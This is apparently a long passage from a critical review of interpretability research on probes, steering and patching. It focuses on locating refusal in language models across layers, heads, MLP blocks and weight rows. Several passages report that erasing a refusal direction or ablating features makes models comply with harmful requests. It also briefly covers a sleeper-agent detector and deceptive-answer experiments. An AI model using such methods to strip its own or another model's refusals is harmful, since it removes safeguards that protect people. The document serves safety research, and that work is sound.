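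Any large enough intervention can change a model's output, so these tests need comparison directions. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), adding difference-of-means directions shifted behavior the intended way by an average of 0.124 across 109 settings. Three kinds of control direction had average effects near zero: random directions of the same length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the tested ones did. The shuffled-label control is particularly useful for probes because it keeps the examples and the procedure but removes the link between the labels and the behavior.

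In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned erasure into a general test of whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect. They worked with BERT, an early transformer that predicts words. Erasing one direction is rarely enough to hide a property, so they trained a linear probe, erased its directions, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until probes were at most about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with about 94 percent of the time before any erasure. As a control, they also erased the same number of random directions.

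| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy, random erasure | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
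| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer with about 84 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing the most common label, but erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to establish this. Their result for grammatical relations is also hard to interpret, because the erasure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and random erasure did nearly as much damage.

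The phrase boundaries may be left over from earlier layers, where Elazar and colleagues suggest BERT uses them. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, erasing phrase ends harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6. Information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later component removes it, so a probe can still read it after the model has stopped using it.

Erasure can also miss information that the model uses. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Later layers had rebuilt most of it, probably from information that linear erasure left behind. As Barez and colleagues note, unchanged behavior after erasure may mean only that the model has another copy of the information or another way to produce the behavior.

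### Directions that fit noise

A probe can also fail because its direction consists largely of noise. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied how this depends on regularization. Their probes predict a number instead of a class. An unregularized probe minimizes the squared prediction error, and a ridge probe adds the penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. Along each principal component of the activations (uncorrelated directions ordered by variance), the fitted weight is

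$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples.

Suppose a probe is fit on $n=8{,}000$ examples to predict a target with a standard deviation of 1. The model uses a component that has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target. Its covariance with the target is 1, so without a penalty its weight is 1/4 = 0.25. A second component has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relation to the target. Sampling error still gives it a covariance of about $0.01/\sqrt{8000}=0.00011$, and dividing by its variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1, over four times the first component's weight. With a penalty of $\lambda=10{,}000$, the weights fall to 0.19 and 0.00009.

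Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with the birth years of famous people. They fitted probes to layer 8 at the last token of each name, then took pairs of people and replaced the first person's value along the probe's direction with the second's. If the model uses that direction, its predicted birth decade for the first person should change to the second person's. They also tested a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, for which they could calculate the correct output after any change. As a reference, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction on the results of interventions, regardless of how well the value can be read from it.

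| Model | Direction | Prediction error, fitted data | Prediction error, new data | Intervention error | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularized | 0.067 | 0.38 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 0.28 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | not reported | 6.4 | 0° |
| Small transformer | Unregularized | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0049 | 0.002 | 28.9° |
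| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | not reported | 0.002 | 0° |

The unregularized probes had the lowest prediction error on the data used to fit them, but interventions along their directions barely changed the output. In Llama, the intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Testing on new data would have revealed the problem in Llama, where the unregularized probe's prediction error rose to 0.38. In the small transformer, however, the unregularized probe still predicted ten times more accurately than the ridge probe on new data, so ordinary validation would have led to choosing the wrong probe.

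Components that are useless individually could still matter in combination, so Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search among the 100 components with the largest weights in Llama's unregularized probe. They found no direction that affected the output.

In both models, intervention error fell as the regularization penalty grew, then rose again. A very large penalty makes the weights proportional to the covariance, which for a yes-or-no property is the difference of means, so the difference of means isn't necessarily the best direction for interventions either. The ridge probe in Llama also removed only about half of the intervention error. The experiment covers one language model and one property, which earlier work had already shown how to manipulate.

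Most refusal and honesty probes use logistic regression, which the theory doesn't cover, but similar instability occurs there too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic probes for truth in Gemma-2-9B with different amounts of regularization. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent. But the 30 sparse-autoencoder features with the most weight in the most heavily regularized probe and the top 30 in the unregularized probe had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.07. A list of the features a probe relies on can therefore depend mostly on how strongly the probe was regularized.

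### Which features carry a probe's effect

For their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues chose a truth direction that involves no such setting and does affect behavior. They told Gemma to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". Erasing the direction at layer 20 changed Gemma's answer on 18.1 percent of statements. They then asked which of the 16,384 features in a sparse autoencoder account for this effect.

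They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's, and by the magnitude of the gradient of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit. The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common, compared with about 2 expected by chance. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.10. They also built a set of features that ranked fairly high on both lists, and trained a mask to find the few features that best reproduce the probe's score. All sets in the table contain 16 features.

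| Features ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe moved the probe's score three times as much as the shared set did, but changed half as many answers. They made up 13.9 percent of the residual stream's length, compared with 5.7 percent for the shared set, so a weaker intervention can't explain why they changed fewer answers.

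The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports, because the most effective set came from the probe alone. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is proportional to its alignment times its activation. Alignment alone doesn't reflect whether the feature is active, just as gradient magnitude doesn't reflect how much an activation changes between prompts. The mask uses both alignment and activation but not the model's answers, yet ablating its 16 features had nearly the same effect as erasing the whole direction.

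It is less certain whether these features represent truth. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the shared set changed 86 of Gemma's answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of causal control. But Gemma had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so there were few "False" answers to change. Ablation changed 12 percent of the "True" answers and 4 percent of the "False" ones. Features that only promote answering "True", whatever the statement, could also produce this pattern.

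### The best layer for reading and the best layer for intervening

Researchers often intervene at the layer with the highest probe accuracy, which would fail in a case Cacioli (2026) reports in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*. In Llama-3-8B, distances between the activations for different numbers closely follow the differences between the numbers' logarithms, most clearly in late layers. Cacioli fitted a ridge probe for magnitude and shifted activations along its direction while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The shift affected the answer 4.07 times as much as shifts along random directions at layer 5, but only 1.22 times as much at layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest.

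The evidence for a gap is weaker in Mistral-7B, where the ratios were 2.85 at layer 13 and 2.29 at layer 22. The effects were also small, about 2.8 percentage points at Llama's layer 5. Cacioli fitted the probe to only 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions, which guarantees a perfect fit at every layer and leaves the direction poorly determined. A late layer could also use magnitude in a form that a shift along one direction doesn't affect.

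There is a related gap between identifying a request and refusing it. Maskey and colleagues' probes identified which of five tasks a prompt contained with 80 percent accuracy at the first layer and 99 percent by layer 6, partly because each task had its own standard wording. Probes for whether the model would mistakenly refuse improved more gradually and peaked in the middle layers. Patching single attention heads turned few mistaken refusals into answers. The heads that did so were in late layers, and the best changed only 3 of 49. A probe can therefore identify the task almost perfectly in an early layer without showing where refusal is located.

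The best layer for intervention can be earlier or later than the best layer for reading. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studies emotion in three multimodal models. The best probe layer varied across nearly the whole depth of the models, while steering worked best in a narrow band of middle-to-late layers. The paper reports a causal gap of about 26-fold in Qwen2.5-Omni.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares two language models with the same architecture but different training objectives. One was easiest to read at layer 8 but easiest to steer at layers 5 to 7. In the other, steering worked better at layers 8 to 10, and the paper reports no gap between the best layers for reading and steering. The gap may therefore depend more on training than on architecture, though one pair of models isn't enough evidence to establish this.

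Reading and intervention can also agree. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, and found that a direction separating visual from textual activations was both easiest to read and most important at layer 5. Erasing it there lowered accuracy on written navigation puzzles by 27.6 points and slightly raised accuracy on logic problems. The direction accounted for only 0.14 percent of the activations' variation, so a low-variance direction isn't necessarily noise. In one part of another model, BAGEL, a probe on the corresponding direction was 73 percent accurate, but erasing the direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

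### When a probe is enough

A probe can still be a good way to locate a behavior if researchers select it by its effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen ridge probes with different penalties, each for prediction alone, and kept the one with the lowest intervention error. Its direction was within 26 degrees of the DAS direction in Llama. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the two methods agree substantially despite their different objectives. But the researchers used the same data to choose the penalty and measure the effect. A study of refusal should choose the layer and penalty on one set of prompts and test the intervention on another.

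A direction can be useful for monitoring a behavior even if it doesn't cause that behavior. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a difference of means from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior, yet the detector identified triggered behavior with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues think it works because triggered and normal activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. If so, the detector's direction is weak evidence about where the behavior originates.

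## Refusal in layers, attention heads and MLP blocks

The best-known claim about where refusal is located comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the residual stream by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones, then tested it by intervention in a wide range of open models. Erasing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal on those prompts.

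The result doesn't show which heads and MLP blocks write the direction or respond to it, or whether it is the only such direction.

### One direction or several

Later work found several refusal directions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues that multiple independent directions control refusal. It also cites Joad and colleagues (2026), who computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refused request. All eleven directions induced refusal about equally well and differed mainly in how the model phrased the refusal.

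In Gemma-2-9B, Khindkar and Povarova compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" For each category, they ablated the 250 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 that best separated that category from neutral questions.

| Features ablated | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
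| Features for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Features for questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random features changed nothing. The drop to 35 percent, apparently the largest effect in the table, was measured with a classifier that recognizes refusal phrases. When another model graded how far the replies complied, on a scale from 0 to 5, the average rose by only 0.20, with a confidence interval that included zero. Most of the replies that were no longer refusals were evasions. For harmful requests, the average rose by 0.85, so that ablation did make the model comply more. Each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts.

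Ablating the features for harmful requests had almost no effect at layer 9. At layer 31, it affected questions about the model nearly as much as harmful requests, without the specificity seen at layer 20.

Adding a direction can change the wording of a refusal without changing whether the model refuses. Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests while Gemma responded to questions about itself, which it already refused to answer. It still refused more than 80 percent of them, but words like "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16.

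*Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized* reports that no single layer is necessary for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. Erasing each layer's own refusal direction worked equally well with and without layer 12, even though layer 12's direction is effective when applied throughout the model. But this shows only that erasing at layer 12 is unnecessary. The model could still compute refusal there, because the residual stream carries any refusal signal from layer 12 to layer 13, where the next erasure probably removes most of it.

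### Nine fine-tuned models

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that carry refusal in models they had trained to refuse. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good replies. Reasoning-augmented SFT adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, trains on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. The two SFT versions used 20,000 prompts, but ORPO used a different set of 11,179, so some of the differences between ORPO and the SFT versions may come from the data. They trained each combination of model and method only once.

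With 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they

1. patched refusal out of the residual stream at each layer, and kept the five layers with the largest effects;
2. used attribution patching to score the MLP blocks and attention heads in those layers;
3. patched the five MLP blocks and the five highest-scoring heads exactly.

Layer effects peaked late in all nine models, partly because of the method. Any patch that includes the last token position must have an effect of 1 after the final layer, because the next-token logits then depend only on the activations at that position. A late peak shows that the decision is present at the last position by that layer, but earlier components may have computed it.

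In the table, components with positive effects support refusal, and those with negative effects work against it. The last column gives the average Spearman correlation between the patching ranking and the rankings from 1,000 random resamples of the prompt pairs.

| Model | Training | Main effects by exact patching | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SFT | Head 25 in layer 30: −0.33 | 0.75 |
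| Llama | Reasoning SFT | MLP 31: +0.90; head 25 in layer 30: −0.20 | 0.81 |
| Llama | ORPO | Spread over several MLP blocks; head 25 in layer 30: −0.15 | 0.63 |
| Gemma | SFT | All components between +0.24 and +0.47 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Reasoning SFT | MLP 39: −0.44; MLP 37: +0.25; heads −0.09 to +0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | ORPO | All components between +0.24 and +0.47 | 0.39 |
| Qwen | SFT | Late MLP blocks positive, led by MLP 32 | 0.79 |
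| Qwen | Reasoning SFT | MLP 31: −0.36 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | ORPO | MLP 32: +0.48; head 11 in layer 31: +0.19 | 0.87 |

MLP blocks had the largest effects in most of these models. The main exception is head 25 in Llama, which works against refusal under all three training methods.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the uniform effects in Gemma as redundant encoding. But redundancy should make the effects small, since patching one component leaves its backups in place. Ten components with effects of at least 0.24 add up to at least 2.4, more than twice the full distance between the two prompts. This pattern would arise if the components depended on one another, or if they ran in sequence and each patch disturbed the later ones. A fault common to every patch could also produce it. In their steering experiments, the added code sometimes changed the model's output even at a strength of zero. Patching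 each component with its own unchanged value would test for such a fault, since it should have no effect.

The stability figures, which range from 0.39 to 0.93, describe patching alone, but they limit how closely gradients can be expected to agree with it. If patching results from two samples of prompts correlate at only 0.39, a gradient estimate from a third sample is unlikely to match either one well. The lowest values come from the two Gemma models whose components have nearly equal effects, so small changes easily reorder the ranking. The leading component was more stable than the full ranking. It stayed in the top five in at least 79 percent of resamples for every model, and in at least 95 percent for seven of the nine.

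### When the gradient has the wrong sign

Attribution patching and exact patching gave opposite signs for several MLP blocks in Gemma and Qwen. Nguyen and colleagues say this is because attribution patching captures a component's direct effect on refusal but misses its indirect effects through later components. That can't be right for a gradient from a full backward pass, which runs through every later layer and so includes all the indirect paths to first order.

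Including those paths can even cause the wrong sign. Suppose that replacing an MLP block's output with its value on the harmless prompt directly lowers the refusal metric by 3, while a later block first counteracts the change and then stops. With $t$ running from 0 (the original output) to 1 (the replacement), let

$$m(t)=6-3t+5t(1-t).$$

The metric falls from 6 to 3, but its slope at $t=0$ is $-3+5=2$, so attribution patching predicts a rise to 8. If the metric is −4 on the harmless prompt, the normalized effect is 0.3 and the estimate is −0.2. The direct effect alone would have had the correct sign. The error comes from curvature, because the estimate extrapolates the later block's initial rate of response, which does not stay constant.

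Some of the sign flips could also come from the formulas. Nguyen and colleagues divide the patching effect by the change in the metric from the harmful prompt to the harmless one, but they don't divide the attribution score by it. This change is normally negative, so even a perfect attribution score would have the opposite sign to the patching effect for every component. If they compared the two scores without correcting for this, the methods agree on the blocks where the signs differ.

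Normalized effects can also have the wrong sign when a model refuses both prompts in a pair, because the denominator is then near zero and can be positive or negative. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the Gemma ORPO model twice under the same conditions, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. They acknowledge that this could affect the normalized effects.

They interpret the flips as evidence that training changes how MLP blocks interact with refusal. To support this, they would need to show that flips are rarer in the base models or on unrelated tasks. Wulff and Cangelosi also found opposite signs in a robot-control model, so these can occur without refusal training.

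The comparison is too narrow to show how well gradients locate refusal. The study selected its five layers by activation patching, so it doesn't test whether gradients would have identified them. It ran exact patching only on the heads that attribution patching ranked in the top five, so it would miss any important head ranked lower.

### Heads that trigger refusal and blocks that write it

Direct logit attribution measures only direct effects. It computes how much a component's output adds to the refusal logits relative to the answer logits, ignoring what later components do with that output. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, compared this method with ablation and activation patching on the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B, using 24 pairs of politically sensitive and neutral prompts.

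| Method | Where the leading heads are | Rank of head 17 in layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Layers 28 to 35 | Below 150th |
| Erasing the political direction from the head's output | Layers 22 and 23 | 6th |
| Activation patching in both directions | Layer 17 | 1st |

Head 17 attends to the sensitive words, and Frank calls it a gate because later heads amplify its output. Zeroing it weakened five of six later heads by 5 to 26 percent. Direct logit attribution does not detect the head because almost all of its influence passes through other components. But "gate" overstates its importance, because replacing its activation with the one from the neutral prompt reduced the refusal signal by only 1.1 percent.

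Frank repeated the search in twelve models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Ablation and patching ranked the same head first in only four. Frank concludes that patching is the only reliable method for large models, because the largest ablation effect was 58 times smaller in Qwen2.5-72B than in Qwen2.5-7B. But this assumes that patching selects the right head. The two interventions also differ, since this ablation removes one direction from a head's output while patching replaces all of it.

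When a request is harmful, MLP blocks seem to write most of the final refusal signal to the residual stream. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained probes to read harmfulness from the outputs of attention modules and MLP blocks. They also converted the residual stream to logits before and after adding each output, and compared how strongly the logits favored refusal tokens over compliance tokens.

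Harmfulness was easier to read from attention outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In all 18 chat models, MLP blocks added more to refusal on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. Chat training increased this MLP contribution in every pair of base and chat models but did not consistently make harmfulness easier to read. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23 percent of the positive MLP contribution in base models and 64 percent in chat models.

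Like direct logit attribution, this measure misses effects that pass through later layers, so a head like Frank's would score close to zero. Weng and colleagues therefore also patched early attention outputs, which changed the refusal score at the end of the network. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much more of this change than restoring the later attention outputs did. This is evidence that early attention influences refusal through the MLP blocks, and it is consistent with the large MLP effects that Nguyen and colleagues measured.

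However, the relative contribution of attention heads and MLP blocks depends on the prompts. On Frank's larger set of 120 prompt pairs, attention heads supplied about 77 percent of the direct contribution in Qwen3-8B, and MLP blocks about 23 percent. On prompts about a single topic, the MLP share was about 61 percent.

Results also depend on where in the text researchers measure. In six Qwen models that reason before answering, Weng and colleagues found that the MLP contribution to refusal stayed weak throughout the reasoning and jumped at the position just before the answer. A patch at the end of the prompt could miss that jump.

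### Recognition layers and execution layers

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish layers where a model recognizes harm from layers where it carries out the refusal. They define recognition layers as the five where the refusal direction is longest relative to the average activation, and execution layers as the five with the largest patching effects. They steered the models toward refusal at each set of layers and counted how many of 250 adversarial prompts still got a harmful reply. They also tested general knowledge to check whether steering damaged the models. The table compares results without steering to results at the highest steering strength they used.

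| Model | Layers steered | Harmful replies | Knowledge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | Recognition (22–26) | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | Execution (27, 28, 37, 39, 40) | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Gemma, SFT | Recognition (27–31) | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, SFT | Execution (37–41) | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | Recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
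| Qwen, SFT | Execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Recognition | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Execution | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

In Gemma with reasoning SFT, steering at the recognition layers reduced harmful replies by 18.8 points. Nguyen and colleagues report a reduction of 5.8 points at the execution layers, although the difference between the rates they list is 5.2. In Qwen with ORPO, steering at the execution layers reduced harmful replies slightly more than steering at the recognition layers (10.4 points against 8.8) and left knowledge intact. This is an exception to their conclusion that steering consistently works better at recognition layers.

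Some of the fall in harmful replies in Qwen with SFT could reflect general damage, since knowledge accuracy halved. But at half that strength, steering at the recognition layers lowered harmful replies to 15.6 percent without reducing accuracy, while steering at the execution layers lowered them only to 29.6 percent.

The steering formula may give recognition layers an advantage. It divides the refusal direction by the layer's average activation length, then adds a multiple of the result. Recognition layers are defined as those where this scaled vector is longest, so the same multiplier gives a larger push there. Most recognition layers also come earlier, so more of the network can respond to the push. A fair comparison would make the push the same fraction of the activation's length at every layer.

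Each result also comes from a single run. At zero steering strength, the Qwen ORPO model scored 49.5 percent on general knowledge with the steering code applied at one set of layers and 57.0 percent with it applied at the other, so differences of a few points mean little.

If the gap remains under a fair comparison, patching and steering disagree about the best layers, even though both are interventions. Patching tests which layer's state determines the response, while steering tests where an added signal most influences the rest of the computation. The length of the refusal direction only describes activations, yet in three of the four models, selecting layers by this length worked better for steering than selecting them by patching.

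Steering the single head with the strongest effect was less successful. In Gemma, it barely changed the rate of harmful replies after SFT. After ORPO, it slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts, although the aim was to reduce them. Llama could repeat the question instead of answering even at zero steering strength, so that test provides no evidence about head 25.

### How steering toward or away from refusal works

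*What Drives Representation Steering?* traces which connections carry the effect of a steering vector in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It adapts EAP-IG by comparing runs on the same text with and without the vector, and averaging gradients over ten steering strengths in between. The metric is the logit of the steered model's choice of next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's choice, computed at every position in the reply where the two choices differ. Unlike most refusal metrics, this metric covers the whole reply.

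The gradients selected a circuit of about 10 percent of the connections in Gemma, 11 percent in Llama and 8 percent in Qwen. With all other connections held at their unsteered values, these circuits restored 85 percent of the steering effect on the metric. The remaining connections restored almost none of it, which is evidence against a second route that could carry the effect alone.

The case study then compared three refusal vectors at the same layer of Gemma and of Llama. One was the difference of means, one was trained on example replies, and one was trained on preferences between replies. Their cosine similarities were 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90 percent or more. The overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the size of the smaller circuit. An overlap of 90 percent corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.82 if the circuits are the same size, but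 0.22 if one is four times as large as the other.

A stronger test used the circuit found for one vector while steering with another. This preserved most of the steering effect, whereas random circuits twice the size preserved less than 10 percent. Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore act through mostly the same components.

Almost none of the highest-scoring connections led to attention queries or keys, which determine where a head attends. Most led to MLP blocks, to the final conversion into logits, or to attention values, which determine what a head copies. Gradients can miss queries and keys when attention is saturated, so this result had to be checked with interventions, which agreed with the gradients. Freezing all attention weights at their unsteered levels reduced steering performance by an average of 8.8 percent, while freezing the attention values reduced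 it by 64 percent. Removing the vector's direct input to the MLP blocks reduced it by 45 percent.

The result doesn't extend to ordinary refusal. Steering adds the vector at every token position, so heads can read it without changing where they attend. In ordinary refusal, heads have to attend to the harmful words in the prompt and copy information about them to the position where the reply begins.

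Much of each vector was also unnecessary for steering. The researchers used the average gradient for each dimension of the residual stream to identify the least useful entries of the vectors, then set those entries to zero. Steering kept most of its effect with about 85 percent of the entries removed in Gemma, 88 percent in Qwen and 96 percent in Llama. Removing the smallest entries instead worked up to about 80 percent, so the gradient's advantage was modest until the vectors became very sparse. Removing random entries worked up to about 40 percent, which suggests that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many dimensions.

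### Features upstream of the refusal direction

Gradients can also suggest which concepts lead a model to activate the refusal direction. In Gemma-2-2B, researchers computed the gradient of the refusal direction's strength at layer 15 with respect to the activations at layer 5. To score each sparse-autoencoder feature, they took the dot product of this gradient with the feature's direction and summed the results over the prompt. A high score means adding a little of the feature would strengthen the refusal direction.

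They tried this on three borderline prompts that Gemma normally answers. For a request about hugging someone, the leading features included ones for sexual content and domination. For a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, the features included ones for infectious disease and death. For a question about getting a client to pay, the features included ones for scams.

To test the candidates, the researchers added each feature at layer 5 at roughly the highest strength it reaches on ordinary text. They added it only while Gemma processed the prompt, so it couldn't directly affect the wording of the reply. Gemma began to refuse, and its reasons matched the feature. With the infectious disease feature added, it warned of a "potentially dangerous pathogen". On the hugging prompt, randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal direction.

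This shows that adding the features can cause refusal, but not that they cause the model's natural refusals. Testing that would require ablating them on prompts the model already refuses. The score also ignores whether a feature is active, so it can select a concept that the prompt doesn't evoke. The researchers chose the three prompts by hand and expected the method to find less interpretable features on prompts further from the border between refusal and compliance.

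## Refusal in neurons and weights

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 weight rows, too many to test one at a time. Researchers looking for refusal in rows, neurons or single weights therefore rank them with a score that is quick to compute and intervene only on a selected set. Eswar and colleagues call such a score a selector and tested seven by intervention.

### Seven selectors on ordinary text

The first half of the audit measures how important rows are to the model in general, not to refusal specifically. For each selector, Eswar and colleagues ranked all rows in one list, set the lowest-ranked share to zero, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. They then started again from the intact model and zeroed the highest-ranked share. If a selector ranks rows well, perplexity should rise much less in the first test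 than in the second.

They also measured rank stability, the Spearman correlation between a ranking computed from 8 text samples and one computed from 128. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before any edit.

| Selector | Score for a row | Rank stability | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random number | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
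| Magnitude | Average size of its weights | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | Size of its weights times typical size of their inputs | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | Average size of its output | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| LRP | Relevance | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged from a zero baseline | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | Average of the LRP and integrated-gradient ranks | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

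Ranking rows by average activation gives almost the same order with 8 samples as with 128. But zeroing the rows ranked least important makes the model about as bad as guessing uniformly among its roughly 128,000 tokens. Weight sizes and typical activations barely change from one text to the next, so scores based on them are reproducible whether or not they measure importance.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid ranking. The table supports only the claim that stability is not sufficient. Even the least stable ranking, LRP's, has a correlation of 0.913, so the table includes no unstable ranking that could show whether stability is necessary.

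Their summary measure, the second perplexity minus the first, also obscures how badly average activation fails. Average activation has a gap of 790,875, more than half that of integrated gradients, because a ruined model's perplexity can be almost any huge number. In average loss, the gap is 1.9 for average activation, 9.2 for LRP, 9.6 for integrated gradients and 10.1 for the consensus. Even the consensus picks rows that the model needs. Zeroing the 30 percent of rows it picked as expendable lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 0.67 to 0.39, where a ruined model scores about 0.3.

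A layer-matched control tests whether the choice of rows matters, or only the choice of layers. It zeroes as many rows in each layer as the selector did, but picks them at random. For integrated gradients, the control raised perplexity to 1,301, against 98 for the selected rows. For LRP, the control raised perplexity less than the selected rows did, both here (459 against 830) and in Qwen3-8B (649 against 724). Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with the consensus, which obscures the LRP result. On ordinary text, LRP's success at finding dispensable rows seems to come from its choice of layers.

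They also argue that rows on which LRP and integrated gradients disagree carry more signal than rows on which they agree. Zeroing the low-ranked rows that only LRP selected gave a perplexity of 28, better than the 66 from zeroing the consensus rows. But the two methods share about two-thirds of their selections, so the rows unique to LRP should make up about 10 percent of the model, not 30. Zeroing the consensus's lowest 10 percent gave a perplexity of 16, which is better than 28. Unless they zeroed the same number of rows in both cases, the comparison doesn't support the claim.

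### Installing refusal by zeroing rows

The second half of the audit applies the selectors to refusal in four chat models. The prompts come from CAST, a dataset that matches harmful requests with harmless ones in five categories. For each category, Eswar and colleagues used 64 pairs to

1. score how far each row raises or lowers the refusal metric, keeping only the amounts by which it lowers it;
2. average these amounts over harmful and harmless prompts separately, and convert each average to a percentile rank within the row's layer;
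3. subtract the harmless rank from the harmful one, then subtract a penalty if the row matters for ordinary text;
4. zero the rows with the highest results.

With a penalty weight of 0.5, a row at the 95th percentile on harmful prompts, the 40th on harmless prompts and the 20th on ordinary text would score 0.95 − 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45. High-scoring rows push toward compliance specifically on harmful requests.

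Before the edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 49 percent of the hate requests and 2 percent of the legal ones. After an edit using LRP, integrated gradients or the consensus, it refused 82 to 95 percent of hate and crime requests and at most 8 percent of the matched harmless ones. Using average activation instead lowered refusal in every category. These rates are the best of 36 combinations of penalty and number of rows, and neighboring combinations gave rates within about 10 to 20 percentage points of them.

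The edit was less selective on harder tests. On harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 22 to 34 points, even in the hate and crime edits.

Eswar and colleagues then compared LRP's rows with three random selections per category, matched layer by layer.

| Category | Rows zeroed | Refusal rate, LRP's rows | Refusal rate, random rows | Difference |
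|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Adult content | 1% | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
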